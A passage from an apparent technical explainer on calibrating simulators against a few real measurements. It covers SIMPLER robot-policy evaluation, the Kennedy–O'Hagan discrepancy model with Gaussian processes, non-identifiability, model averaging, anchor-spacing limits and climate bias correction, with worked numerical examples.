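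In testing, the engineer also has to consider whether the parameter varies in reality. Parcel weights differ between deliveries, so the engineer should average the simulated success rate over realistic weights. But a particular robot's brake delay has a single value, which the engineer doesn't know. If the robot succeeds in 84% of deliveries at the shortest plausible delay and 62% at the longest, the average of 73% may be far from the robot's real success rate, so the engineer should report the range from 62% to 84%.

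Readers of a test result need to know which settings rest on evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, describe a system in which a coding agent rebuilds a robot task in simulation from one short recording. The agent labels every quantity as measured, fitted, assumed or unknown, and randomises the uncertain ones. For the delivery robot, the labels might look like this:

| Quantity | Label | Basis | Use in the test |
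|---|---|---|---|
| Floor grip | Measured | Five meter readings | Set to the readings |
| Brake delay | Fitted | Stopping distances at two speeds | Run over the range that fits |
| Parcel's centre of mass | Assumed | Middle of the box | Vary within the box |
| Wheel wear next month | Unknown | None | Vary widely |

The same system limits how much the agent may tune. It runs short trials of the skills that a task needs on several versions of the simulator, and selects the version that passes them all with the fewest changes. So far it has such trials only for handling cloth. Zhang and colleagues built the system to produce training data, and their robot experiments do not isolate the effect of the labels. The reasons for labelling are practical, since it takes little effort and keeps people from mistaking a guess for a measurement.

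### A worked case: SIMPLER

The simulated robot arms of Li and colleagues, which they named SIMPLER, are a 2024 starting point for testing policies in simulation after training them on real data. For anchors they took a small sample of recorded movements from public datasets, so they needed no new robot time. They replayed the commands without any feedback from the result, and the distance to minimise between the simulated and real paths of the hand was

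L(p, d) = (1/T) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>‖ + (1/T) Σ<sub>i</sub> arcsin( ‖R<sub>i</sub> − R′<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>F</sub> / 2√2 )

where p and d are the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints, x<sub>i</sub> and R<sub>i</sub> are the real position and orientation of the hand at step *i* of T, and the primes mark the simulated values. The second term is half the angle between the two orientations. Adding a length to an angle involves a judgement about their relative importance: with positions in metres, an error of 1 cm counts as much as a rotation of about 1.1°.

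Three rounds of simulated annealing, each over a narrower range than the last, produced one best setting. When the simulated arm replayed the commands of a successful grasp, it missed a drink can before the fit and picked it up afterwards.

The policies choose their actions from camera images, so the simulated images had to match the real ones as well. Li and colleagues erased the robot and the movable objects from a real video frame and used the result as the background of the simulated scene. They also projected photographed textures onto the simulated objects and adjusted the colours of the arm. In a test of three policies on opening and closing drawers, these steps together halved the average gap between real and simulated success rates, from 27.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Matching the background and the drawer but not the robot left a gap of 25.3 points and produced a less accurate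 ranking of the policies than no matching at all.

To judge the result, Li and colleagues compared real and simulated success rates across policies with two measures. The *Pearson correlation* r shows how closely the pairs of rates follow a rising straight line. For real rates R<sub>i</sub> and simulated rates S<sub>i</sub> with means R̄ and S̄,

r = Σ<sub>i</sub> (R<sub>i</sub> − R̄)(S<sub>i</sub> − S̄) / √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (R<sub>i</sub> − R̄)² · Σ<sub>i</sub> (S<sub>i</sub> − S̄)² )

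It is 1 for a perfect line and near 0 if the rates have no linear relation. When all the policies are about equally good, small chance differences can change r drastically. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, looks at the ranking instead. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, and otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

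MMRV = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| · 1[(S<sub>i</sub> < S<sub>j</sub>) ≠ (R<sub>i</sub> < R<sub>j</sub>)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two orders differ and 0 when they agree, so a perfect ranking scores 0. These are the results for picking up the can, with 75 real trials for nearly every policy:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
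| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The simulator reverses the order of the top three policies. The worst violation is 6.7 points for the first and third of these, and 5.4 points for RT-2-X, which is second. The other three policies have no violations, so MMRV is (0.067 + 0.067 + 0.054)/6 = 0.031. A difference of 6.7 points is five successes in 75 trials, which could easily be chance. The correlation is 0.976.

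Yet five of the six simulated rates are between 11 and 21 points too low. Adding the same number to every simulated rate changes neither r nor MMRV, so neither measure can detect the same error in every rate. Li and colleagues wanted a reliable ranking and did not expect the rates to match. A company that needs to know how often its robot will succeed would still have to correct the simulated rate.

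The accuracy of the arm's fit affected the ranking. When Li and colleagues replaced the stiffness and damping with two less accurate settings, the distance L rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and 0.432, and MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100. The can's mass, which they had looked up, and the friction values, which they had assumed from typical materials, mattered less. Varying the mass from 10 to 80 g and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2 left MMRV at 0.031 every time, though the success rates of individual policies shifted moderately. The assumed values were therefore good enough for ranking policies, but less clearly good enough for estimating their success rates.

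More accurate physics could not remove errors caused by the images. When the task was to move one object near another, Octo-Base succeeded in 35.0% of real trials but 4.2% of simulated ones, which ranked it below a policy that had barely begun training. On the can task, its simulated success rate ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on how the arm was coloured. Li and colleagues checked this sensitivity on the real robot by wrapping its arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0%, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

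They also tried domain randomisation for the images, averaging each policy's score over varied backgrounds, lighting, table textures and distracting objects. Across three tasks, the average correlation was 0.778, compared with 0.924 for matched images. When the real scene is known, matching the images to it works better than randomising them. However, a simulator that agrees with real results on these policies may not agree on a new one.

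### Known parameter values for a misspecified simulator

Simulation-based inference can give badly wrong results when the simulator is *misspecified*, meaning here that the posterior learned from simulated data is not the right one for real data. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this using a small set of measured parameters paired with their corresponding real observations. In the corridor, the engineer would measure grip and record wheel slip at a few spots, with the aim of inferring grip elsewhere from wheel slip alone.

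Their method, RoPE, first trains a neural network on simulated data to condense each observation into a short summary and turn the summary into a posterior. It then adjusts the summarising part on the true pairs, so that a real observation gets nearly the same summary as simulated observations with the same parameter value. Finally, it matches the new real observations as a group to simulated ones with similar summaries, using a technique called optimal transport. The posterior for a real observation x is a weighted average of the posteriors for its simulated matches x<sub>j</sub>:

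p(θ | x) ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> p(θ | x<sub>j</sub>)

The weights α<sub>j</sub> come from the matching. If a real observation has no clear match, the weights spread out and the posterior moves back towards the prior, which is a safe way to fail.

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on six tasks, two of them with real equipment. In one of those two, RoPE inferred the colour of a lamp and the dimming effect of two filters from photographs, using a simulator that drew only a coloured hexagon. Even with few true pairs, RoPE was the only method that consistently narrowed the prior while giving intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often. With more pairs, networks trained directly on real data matched or outperformed RoPE on several tasks, though their estimates tended to be overconfident. On the lamp task, RoPE still performed better than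 those networks with more than 1,000 pairs.

The method assumes that a real observation holds no information about the parameter that its simulated counterpart lacks. It also assumes that the true pairs come from the same population as the later cases, so an engineer who collects them only on dry floors should not rely on the result for wet ones. All six tasks had few parameters, and Wehenkel and colleagues expect that a small set of pairs may not be enough for tasks with many parameters.

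### More parameters than the anchors can support

An engineer who gives each of the five corridor positions its own friction shift can reproduce all five readings exactly. The sum of squares is then zero, but the fit provides no information about the floor between those positions.

Even a large number of data points may not determine each parameter separately. A recorded arm movement may contain hundreds of positions, but if they all come from the same slow motion, they may determine only one combination of stiffness and damping. Having many parameters also makes it hard to search the full range of settings. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues calibrate particle-physics models with around 20 parameters each, and trying only the combinations of highest and lowest values would take more than half a million simulator runs. They warn that a single best fit can hide quite different settings that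 fit about as well, and that the stated uncertainty may then be too small when the model predicts new conditions.

An engineer can check whether the anchors determine the parameters by running the search from several distant starting points. If the runs return different settings that fit equally well, the anchors do not determine the parameters. The engineer should then use each setting to predict the target quantity. If the predictions agree, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. If they disagree, the next real trial should test the conditions where they differ most. For the delivery robot, that trial is a stop from the highest speed it can safely reach.

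## Modelling the error that remains after fitting

After the engineer lowers the simulated friction by 0.06 everywhere, errors of up to 0.02 remain at the ends of the corridor. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), represented this remaining error with a separate term, the discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) explains that without such a term, the fit adjusts the parameters to compensate for errors in the simulator's structure, which biases the parameter estimates.

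### The terms of the model

For real measurement number *i*, the Kennedy–O'Hagan model is

z<sub>i</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>, θ) + δ(x<sub>i</sub>) + ε<sub>i</sub>

The simulator's output f depends on the conditions x and the parameters θ. The engineer knows x for both the real and the simulated run, but nobody can set or read off θ in the real test. In the corridor, x is the position on the floor. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* gives two examples of θ: the exact acceleration due to gravity, a physical quantity, and the mesh size of a numerical solver, which exists only in the program.

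The discrepancy δ(x) is the same for every measurement at x, while the measurement error ε varies. Averaging repeated readings at x therefore reduces ε but leaves δ(x) unchanged.

Kennedy and O'Hagan expected the discrepancy, δ, to differ from zero because every program rests on simplifications. It is a simple representation of the very complicated difference that many such simplifications produce together. The *Discussion* page in the documentation for mogp-emulator, an emulation software package, warns against looking for a "true" value of δ.

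The model treats δ as a fixed function of the conditions, but a real robot may succeed and then fail from the same starting position. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) points out that the discrepancy can't be treated as fixed if reality is random. It describes an analysis that instead compares quantiles of the real and simulated outcomes, because the difference between two quantiles is not random. Comparing real and simulated success rates under the same conditions would also work.

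### Gaussian processes

The engineer needs δ along the whole corridor but has readings at only a few positions. Kennedy and O'Hagan filled the gaps with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. By definition, the curve's values at any finite set of positions jointly follow a normal distribution.

The prior describes which curves seem plausible before any measurement, and it consists of a mean and a kernel. A mean of zero says that the simulator is as likely to be too low as too high. The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the curve's values at two positions, and a common choice is the squared exponential:

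k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

Here s is the prior standard deviation, which sets the typical size of the discrepancy. The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the discrepancies at two positions falls with distance. With a length scale of 25 m, the correlation is 0.95 for positions 8 m apart, 0.73 at 20 m and 0.06 at 60 m.

This kernel produces very smooth curves. The *Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* describes the Matérn family of kernels, which lets the user choose how smooth the curves are. A rougher kernel would suit a floor made of separate slabs, where grip can change abruptly at a joint. If δ depends on several conditions, such as position and load, each can have its own length scale.

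The measurements turn the prior into a narrower posterior. Let d be the list of measured differences at the anchors, σ the standard deviation of the measurement error and I the identity matrix. K contains the kernel values between every pair of anchors, and k<sub>*</sub> contains those between a new position x<sub>*</sub> and each anchor. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of δ(x<sub>*</sub>) are

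mean = k<sub>*</sub><sup>T</sup> (K + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> d

variance = s² − k<sub>*</sub><sup>T</sup> (K + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> k<sub>*</sub>

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured differences, with weights that depend on how close each anchor is to the new position and to the other anchors. The variance starts at its prior value, s², and falls by an amount that depends on the anchors' positions but not on the values measured there. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance how much a reading at 70 m would reduce the uncertainty at 90 m.

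Emulators often use the same formulas, with simulator runs in place of real anchors. In *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, Chkrebtii (2018) sets σ to zero in that case because a deterministic program returns the same output every time.

### The discrepancy at 42 m

Suppose the engineer has only two of the corridor readings, −0.07 at 30 m and −0.06 at 50 m, and wants to estimate the difference at 42 m. The friction setting is unchanged, so δ represents the whole difference between the floor and the simulator. The prior has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a length scale of 25 m, and each reading has a standard error of 0.01.

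The prior variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, and adding the noise variance of 0.0001 gives 0.0065 for each anchor. The kernel supplies the other three numbers:

- between 30 m and 50 m: 0.0064 × exp(−20²/1250) = 0.004647
- between 42 m and 30 m: 0.0064 × exp(−12²/1250) = 0.005704
- between 42 m and 50 m: 0.0064 × exp(−8²/1250) = 0.006081

The weights of the two anchors solve a pair of equations:

0.0065 w<sub>30</sub> + 0.004647 w<sub>50</sub> = 0.005704

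0.004647 w<sub>30</sub> + 0.0065 w<sub>50</sub> = 0.006081

The solution is w<sub>30</sub> = 0.427 and w<sub>50</sub> = 0.630, so the nearer anchor counts for more. The posterior mean is

0.427 × (−0.07) + 0.630 × (−0.06) = −0.068

and the posterior variance is

0.0064 − (0.427 × 0.005704 + 0.630 × 0.006081) = 0.000133

which is a standard deviation of about 0.0115. If the simulator's grip at 42 m is 0.60, the corrected grip is 0.532, with a 95% range of roughly 0.51 to 0.55.

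A straight line between the two readings would give −0.064 at 42 m. The Gaussian process gives a slightly larger correction because its prior mean is zero. Its curve therefore returns towards zero on either side of the pair of readings, and the smoothest curve that does so bulges slightly between them. With a prior mean of −0.065, the average of the two readings, the Gaussian process would also give −0.064.

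### Far from any anchor

The other corridor readings show what the same two anchors are worth elsewhere.

| Position | Predicted difference | Standard deviation | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m (anchor) | −0.069 | 0.010 | −0.07 |
| 42 m | −0.068 | 0.012 | none |
| 70 m | −0.030 | 0.048 | −0.05 |
| 90 m | −0.009 | 0.075 | −0.04 |

At 90 m, the prediction has almost returned to the prior, so the correction is close to zero and anyone who uses only the predicted value gets nearly the uncorrected simulator output. The standard deviation of 0.075 is a warning, but it too comes almost entirely from the prior. If the engineer had started with a prior standard deviation of 0.02, the stated uncertainty at 90 m could not have exceeded 0.02, whatever the floor was like there.

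The prior mean affects the estimate much more far from the anchors than between them. With a mean of −0.065, the estimate at 90 m is −0.061, which overcorrects by about 0.02, while a mean of zero undercorrects by about 0.03. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a prior mean that could follow a straight line. This would suit the corridor, where the error is linear, but the line would continue past the last anchor whether or not the error still followed it.

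The length scale affects the estimate even between the anchors. With 5 m instead of 25 m, the estimate at 42 m would be −0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.077, because neither anchor would provide much information about a point 8 m away. Two readings are not enough to determine which length scale is right. The *Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* describes including this uncertainty by giving the length scale and the standard deviations their own priors, then averaging the predictions over their posterior. According to the review, this can make the stated intervals more reliable, especially with few data points.

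### Linking cheap and costly simulators

A common variant of the model multiplies the simulator's output by a scale factor ρ before adding the discrepancy:

reality(x) = ρ f(x, θ) + δ(x)

Engineers use the same form to link a fast simulator to a slow one, with the slow simulator taking the place of reality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast program treats the robot's wheels as rigid, while a detailed one calculates how the tyres deform and takes hours for each stop. For three stops, the fast program returns 20, 40 and 60 cm, and the detailed one returns 25, 47 and 69 cm. In each case, the detailed result is 1.1 times the fast one plus 3 cm. For a fourth stop, where the fast program returns 50 cm, the engineer can predict 58 cm without waiting for the detailed program. The engineer can then use a few real stops to link the detailed program to the real robot in the same way, with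 a new scale factor and a new discrepancy.

This saves effort if the simple simulator gets the shape of the response roughly right. The discrepancy is then smoother than the response, and a few runs of a more detailed simulator or a few real trials are enough to estimate it. If the simple simulator leaves out an effect entirely, such as a wheel locking above a certain speed, scaling its output cannot add that effect.

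Estimating a scale factor also requires outputs that vary. The corridor's simulated grip ranges only from 0.58 to 0.62. Multiplying it by 0.9 would lower it by 0.058 to 0.062, and the grip meter could not distinguish this from subtracting 0.06 everywhere. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) treats ρ as a parameter to calibrate alongside θ, so the difficulty that affects θ also affects ρ.

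### Why the fit cannot separate parameters from discrepancy

The corridor readings determine only the sum of the friction shift and the discrepancy. All the rows in this table reproduce the measurements exactly:

| Friction shift | δ at 10 m | δ at 50 m | δ at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

O'Hagan (2014) gives the general argument in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. If r(x) is the real response, then setting δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ) gives a perfect match for any θ. Even unlimited data would reveal only r(x), so they could not determine θ, which statisticians therefore call *non-identifiable*. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper already raised this problem.

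A Bayesian fit still returns a posterior for θ, because the prior on δ gives some rows of the table more weight than others. A zero-mean Gaussian process prior makes small discrepancies more probable and would put the friction shift near −0.06. But this weighting comes from the engineer's assumptions, and the *Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* notes that its influence on the posterior may never disappear, however much data the engineer collects.

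The choice of row doesn't matter for the same robot in the same corridor, because every row predicts the same grip. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. The choice does matter when the company opens a second corridor with the same flooring. The engineer would carry over the friction shift but not the discrepancy, which is specific to the first corridor. If the simulator gives a grip of 0.60 in the second corridor, the top row predicts 0.56 and the bottom row 0.52, a difference of about 8% in braking distance.

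### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied this problem on a machine so simple that nothing else could explain the result. The machine turns effort *x* into work. The simulator says that work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, with a true value of 0.65. In the simulated reality, friction takes a growing share as the effort rises:

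r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The efficiency β still has a clear physical meaning as the slope of this curve at zero effort, before friction has any effect. The curve bends so slightly that it takes many measurements to detect the bend. At *x* = 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work, while the simulator with the correct β predicts 2.60.

O'Hagan reports the results of fitting β without a discrepancy term. Each entry gives the estimate and its standard deviation for measurements spread over a different range of effort.

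| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value is about 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements, and between 6 and 7 with 91. More data narrow the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. The estimate also depends on where the measurements lie, because the best-fitting straight line through the origin has a different slope for different parts of a curve.

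In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools. The example shows that a fit can be useful for one purpose and badly wrong for another. With 91 measurements spread over the first four time units, the fitted simulator predicted a peak temperature of 11.85, close to the true 12.17, but its initial heating rate was 12.77 instead of 10, an error of more than 14 standard deviations. With measurements from the first time unit only, the heating rate was much closer, at 10.57, but the predicted peak was 19.42.

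Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ partly fixed the simple machine's problem. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more measurements. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. More measurements did not improve predictions at an effort of 6, which is outside the range of the data.

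The posterior for β covered the true efficiency once Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built knowledge about friction into the prior for the discrepancy. They required the discrepancy to be zero, with zero slope, at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions mean that friction has no effect when the machine does nothing and increasingly reduces the work as the effort grows. They don't specify the size of the loss.

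### What the remedies assume

An informative prior like this one works if the engineer knows how the simulator goes wrong. This knowledge can be general. For example, a simulator without air resistance will never underestimate a falling object's speed. But O'Hagan warns that the parameter estimates will still be biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind the prior describes. He considers predictions outside the range of the data even harder, because they require good knowledge of how the error behaves where nobody has measured it.

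Other statisticians avoid the need for such knowledge by defining the best setting differently. *L₂ calibration*, which Tuo and Wu developed, defines it as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over a chosen range of conditions:

θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> ∫ ( r(x) − f(x, θ) )² dx

The engineer first smooths the real measurements into an estimate of the curve r(x), then searches for the θ that minimises the integral. This makes θ identifiable, because usually only one setting is closest to a given real curve over a given range. The method needs enough anchors to estimate the real curve, and its basic form returns a single best value of θ without a margin of uncertainty.

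For the simple machine over efforts from 0.1 to 4, the closest line has a slope of 0.565, which the fit without a discrepancy also reaches with unlimited data. L₂ calibration would therefore converge to 0.565, which is correct under the L₂ definition but isn't the machine's efficiency at zero effort. The value also changes with the range, and over efforts from 2 to 6 it is 0.529. A setting chosen this way is useful for running the simulator within the fitted range, but is less informative about the physical quantity it is named after.

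Matthew Plumlee's *orthogonal Gaussian process* (2017) builds a similar definition into the prior on δ. It rules out any discrepancy that a small change in the parameters could imitate. If the simulator is linear in its parameter, f(x, θ) = g(x)θ, the condition is

∫ g(x) δ(x) dx = 0

as *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* sets it out. In the corridor, θ is a constant shift, so g(x) = 1 and the discrepancy must average zero over the floor. Of the three rows in the friction table, only the middle one satisfies this. For a simulator that isn't linear, the condition uses the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) notes that many simulators do not supply these rates and are too slow for the engineer to run them everywhere, so an emulator has to stand in.

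The two approaches are closely related, since no small change of the parameters can reduce the remaining error at the setting that minimises the L₂ distance. *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration* (2017) shows that its version of the orthogonal idea gives the same answer as L₂ calibration in the limit of many data points. This version also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) likewise develops a Bayesian method.

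*Modular fitting* addresses a different confusion, which arises when a slow simulator needs an emulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan's original method estimates the emulator, the parameters and the discrepancy together from all the data. *Calibration and Sensitivity* explains that an inaccurate emulator, an implausible parameter setting and a large discrepancy may then compensate for one another. Liu, Bayarri and Berger found in 2009 that the emulator could stop matching the simulator's own runs because it was also being fitted to the real measurements. In the modular version, the engineer fits the emulator to simulator runs only, then holds it fixed while using the real measurements to estimate θ and δ. This assumes that there are enough simulator runs to build a good emulator without real data. Modular fitting does not make θ identifiable, since the real measurements still determine only the sum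 of the simulator's output and the discrepancy.

The engineer can also measure more than one kind of output. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* reports that modelling several outputs jointly can make the parameters easier to identify. In the corridor, friction affects both the stopping distance and how much the wheels slip while accelerating. If a friction setting needs a large discrepancy to fit one of these measurements, it may need another large, unrelated discrepancy to fit the other. The engineer could then reject that setting if there is reason to expect both discrepancies to be small.

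### When every available simulator is wrong

Instead of adding a discrepancy term, a tester might try several simulators and use the data to choose among them. The usual Bayesian criterion is the *evidence*, the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over the prior on its parameters. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's answer by its evidence. Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, explain why this is risky if all the models are wrong. As data accumulate, the gaps in log-evidence grow in proportion to the number of data points, and nearly all the weight ends up on the model that fits least badly. The stated uncertainty then no longer reflects the disagreement between the models, even though the chosen model may still give a biased answer.

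Their example is the mass of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy NGC 4697. Astronomers infer it from the motion of the surrounding gas, which also responds to the mass of the nearby stars. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues fitted five models of how the stars' mass is distributed to two radio observations, one much sharper than the other. When the models were ranked by evidence, one came first for the blurrier observation and last for the sharper one. Weighting the models by their evidence for both observations together would have given 99.6% of the weight to a model that had come first for neither. The models' estimates of the black hole's mass differed by a typical factor of about 1.2, a spread 2 to 20 times as large as the individual models' average uncertainty.

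They therefore gave the models equal weights within two groups, according to whether the models used images of the stars, and asked how each one responds to errors in the simulator. An *influence map* records how much a model's estimate of one parameter would move if a given data point changed. For measurement errors that follow a normal distribution of known size, it has a simple form:

a<sub>i</sub> = Cov( θ, f<sub>i</sub>(θ) / σ<sub>i</sub> )

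Here the covariance runs over settings drawn from the model's posterior, and f<sub>i</sub>/σ<sub>i</sub> is the simulated value of data point *i* in units of its measurement error. If the plausible settings with a heavier black hole also produce a stronger signal at point *i*, a stronger real signal there will raise the estimated mass. The predicted shift from an error pattern is the sum of each point's error, in the same units, multiplied by its a<sub>i</sub>.

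In the corridor example, the engineer fits one shift to five readings, each with an error of 0.01, so every a<sub>i</sub> is 0.002. If spilled oil lowers the reading at 10 m by 0.02, which is twice the measurement error, the fitted shift falls by 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. The engineer could see this from the average, but in a model with many interacting parameters nobody could work out the effect by inspection. The astronomers estimated each map from 512 posterior draws with one simulator run each, whereas the original fit took about a million runs.

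Yantovski-Barth and colleagues used the influence maps to trace the effect of one simplification that all five models shared, the assumption that the gas's brightness falls off exponentially from the centre. They held the other parameters fixed, replaced the exponential profile with a flexible pixel map, and fitted the pixel map to the data. They then used the influence map to convert the change in the simulated signal into an error in the black hole's mass. Because a flexible pixel map also fits noise, they repeated the procedure on 200 artificial data sets without the flaw and subtracted the average result.

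For the blurrier observation, the three models that inferred the stars' distribution from the gas motion alone overestimated the mass by between 22% and 66%. Fitting these models compensated for the error in the gas profile by rearranging the stars near the centre, where the observation couldn't distinguish stars from the black hole. This improved the fit but made the mass wrong. The two models that took the stars' distribution from images didn't allow this rearrangement, and their error was negligible. After the correction, each of the three models gave consistent masses for the two observations.

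The correction assumes that the estimate responds roughly linearly to the error, and Yantovski-Barth and colleagues think it may be unreliable for the model with the largest shift. They recommend checking large shifts by refitting the whole model with the flexible component included. The correction also fixes only the flaw that someone suspected. All five models assume that the gas moves in circles in a thin disc. If that assumption is wrong, it could shift all five estimates in the same direction, and the error would not show in the spread between them.

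## Correcting the large scale and leaving fine detail unverified

A correction fitted to five grip readings can capture only changes gradual enough to show up in them. Any finer detail in the corrected corridor comes from the simulator. This is good enough for many purposes, as long as the tester knows which part was checked against the readings.

### Separating broad shape from detail

The engineer can split the simulated grip curve by averaging it over a window that slides along the corridor:

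f(x) = L(x) + s(x)

L(x) is the average of f within 10 m on either side of x, and s(x) is the remainder. L holds the large-scale structure, the slowly varying averages and trends, while s holds the fine structure. A dip in grip 3 m wide and 0.05 deep lowers the 20 m average by at most 0.0075, so most of the dip ends up in s. A shorter window would put more of it in L.

Cosmologists split their simulations in a similar way. In *Differentiable fuzzy cosmic web for field-level inference* (2025), Rosselló, Kitaura and colleagues calculate how matter moved under gravity with one approximation for long distances and another for short ones. They join the two with a smoothing kernel whose radius is about 19 million light-years. They trust the resulting map of matter only on a coarse mesh with cells a few megaparsecs wide (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years), not for individual particles.

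Anchors can correct the large-scale structure in two different ways. If the engineer trusts the simulator's broad shape, the anchors only have to fix its offset and scale:

corrected(x) = a + b f(x)

This would suit a simulator built from a survey that shows correctly where the floor is worn but expresses the wear on the wrong friction scale. If the broad shape itself is wrong, the engineer adds a slowly varying curve t(x):

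corrected(x) = f(x) + t(x)

The corridor needs this kind of correction because its error shrinks from one end to the other. The line t(x) = −0.085 + 0.0005x, with x in metres, reproduces all five differences in the original table.

The fine detail remains unverified in both cases. Adding t(x) leaves it unchanged, while a scale factor multiplies it along with everything else. With b = 1.2, a simulated dip of 0.05 becomes 0.06, even though the anchors are not evidence that the dip exists.

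### The limit set by anchor spacing

Readings 20 m apart cannot resolve waves shorter than 40 m, because a wave needs at least two readings per cycle to show its rise and fall. Even a wave of exactly 40 m can disappear if every reading falls where it crosses zero. Shorter waves can also look like longer ones, which is called *aliasing*. The table shows two possible errors in the simulated grip, a 25 m ripple and a 100 m wave.

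| Position | 25 m ripple | 100 m wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| 30 m | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 50 m | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| 60 m (no reading) | −0.016 | +0.016 |
| 70 m | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 90 m | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The five readings are the same whether the error is the 100 m wave or the ripple. An engineer who assumes it is the wave when it is actually the ripple will correct the grip at 60 m in the wrong direction.

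Further assumptions can get around the limit, such as the Gaussian process's length scale, which makes rapid changes improbable before anyone has measured the floor, or the knowledge that the floor consists of identical slabs. Unequal spacing would distinguish the two waves in the table, but five readings still cannot determine more than five independent numbers. To be sure that at least one reading lands in a dip 3 m wide, the engineer would need more than 30 readings along the 100 m corridor.

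### A simulated dip at 42 m

Suppose the simulated grip dips from 0.60 to 0.55 at 42 m. The fitted line gives a correction of −0.085 + 0.0005 × 42 = −0.064, so the corrected grip is 0.486 in the dip and 0.536 beside it. The nearest real readings are at 30 m and 50 m. Those readings would be the same whether the real floor had a worn strip at 42 m, had one at 37 m, or had none and the dip was a simulator error.

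The correction does support an estimate of average grip. The dip covers 3% of the corridor and lowers the average by only 0.0015. If each reading has a standard error of 0.01, the average correction has a standard error of about 0.0045, three times the dip's effect. The engineer can therefore report an average grip of about 0.54 whether or not the dip exists. This assumes that the simulator's error has no ripple that repeats every 20 m, since such a ripple would look like a constant offset in the readings.

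A reading inside the dip could distort the correction elsewhere. If the real floor has a grip of 0.536 at 42 m and no dip, the difference there is −0.014 instead of −0.064. Adding this sixth point to the fit would raise the line by about 0.009 around 42 m, including the floor beside the dip, where the correction had been right. The engineer can reduce this problem by averaging the real and simulated grip over several metres before comparing them, so that both describe the same scale.

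### How climate scientists correct their models

Climate scientists routinely deal with this mismatch of scales. A global climate model calculates averages over grid boxes that are often 100 km or more across, while a flood planner needs the rainfall in one valley. Deriving local values from coarse ones is called *downscaling*. Bias correction, a separate task, adjusts the model's statistics to match observed ones, but many methods are meant to do both at once.

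The simplest methods shift an average. Suppose a weather station has recorded a mean of 10 °C, while a climate model gives 12 °C for the same past period and 15 °C for a future one. *Mean correction* subtracts the model's past error of 2 °C from the simulated future, and *delta change* adds the simulated warming of 3 °C to the station's past record. Both give a future mean of 13 °C, but mean correction keeps the model's sequence of warm and cold days, while delta change keeps the sequence the station recorded in the past.

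Delta change can also treat cold, ordinary and hot days differently. Lange (2019), in *Trend-preserving bias adjustment and statistical downscaling with ISIMIP3BASD (v1.0)*, does this for temperature with

y = x + Q<sub>future</sub>(p) − Q<sub>past</sub>(p)

where x is an observed value, p its rank among the observations as a fraction, and Q the simulated value at that rank. If the hottest simulated days warm by 5 °C and the average ones by 3 °C, the hottest observed days get the larger increase. Lange uses the result as a target distribution, to which he then adjusts the simulated future.

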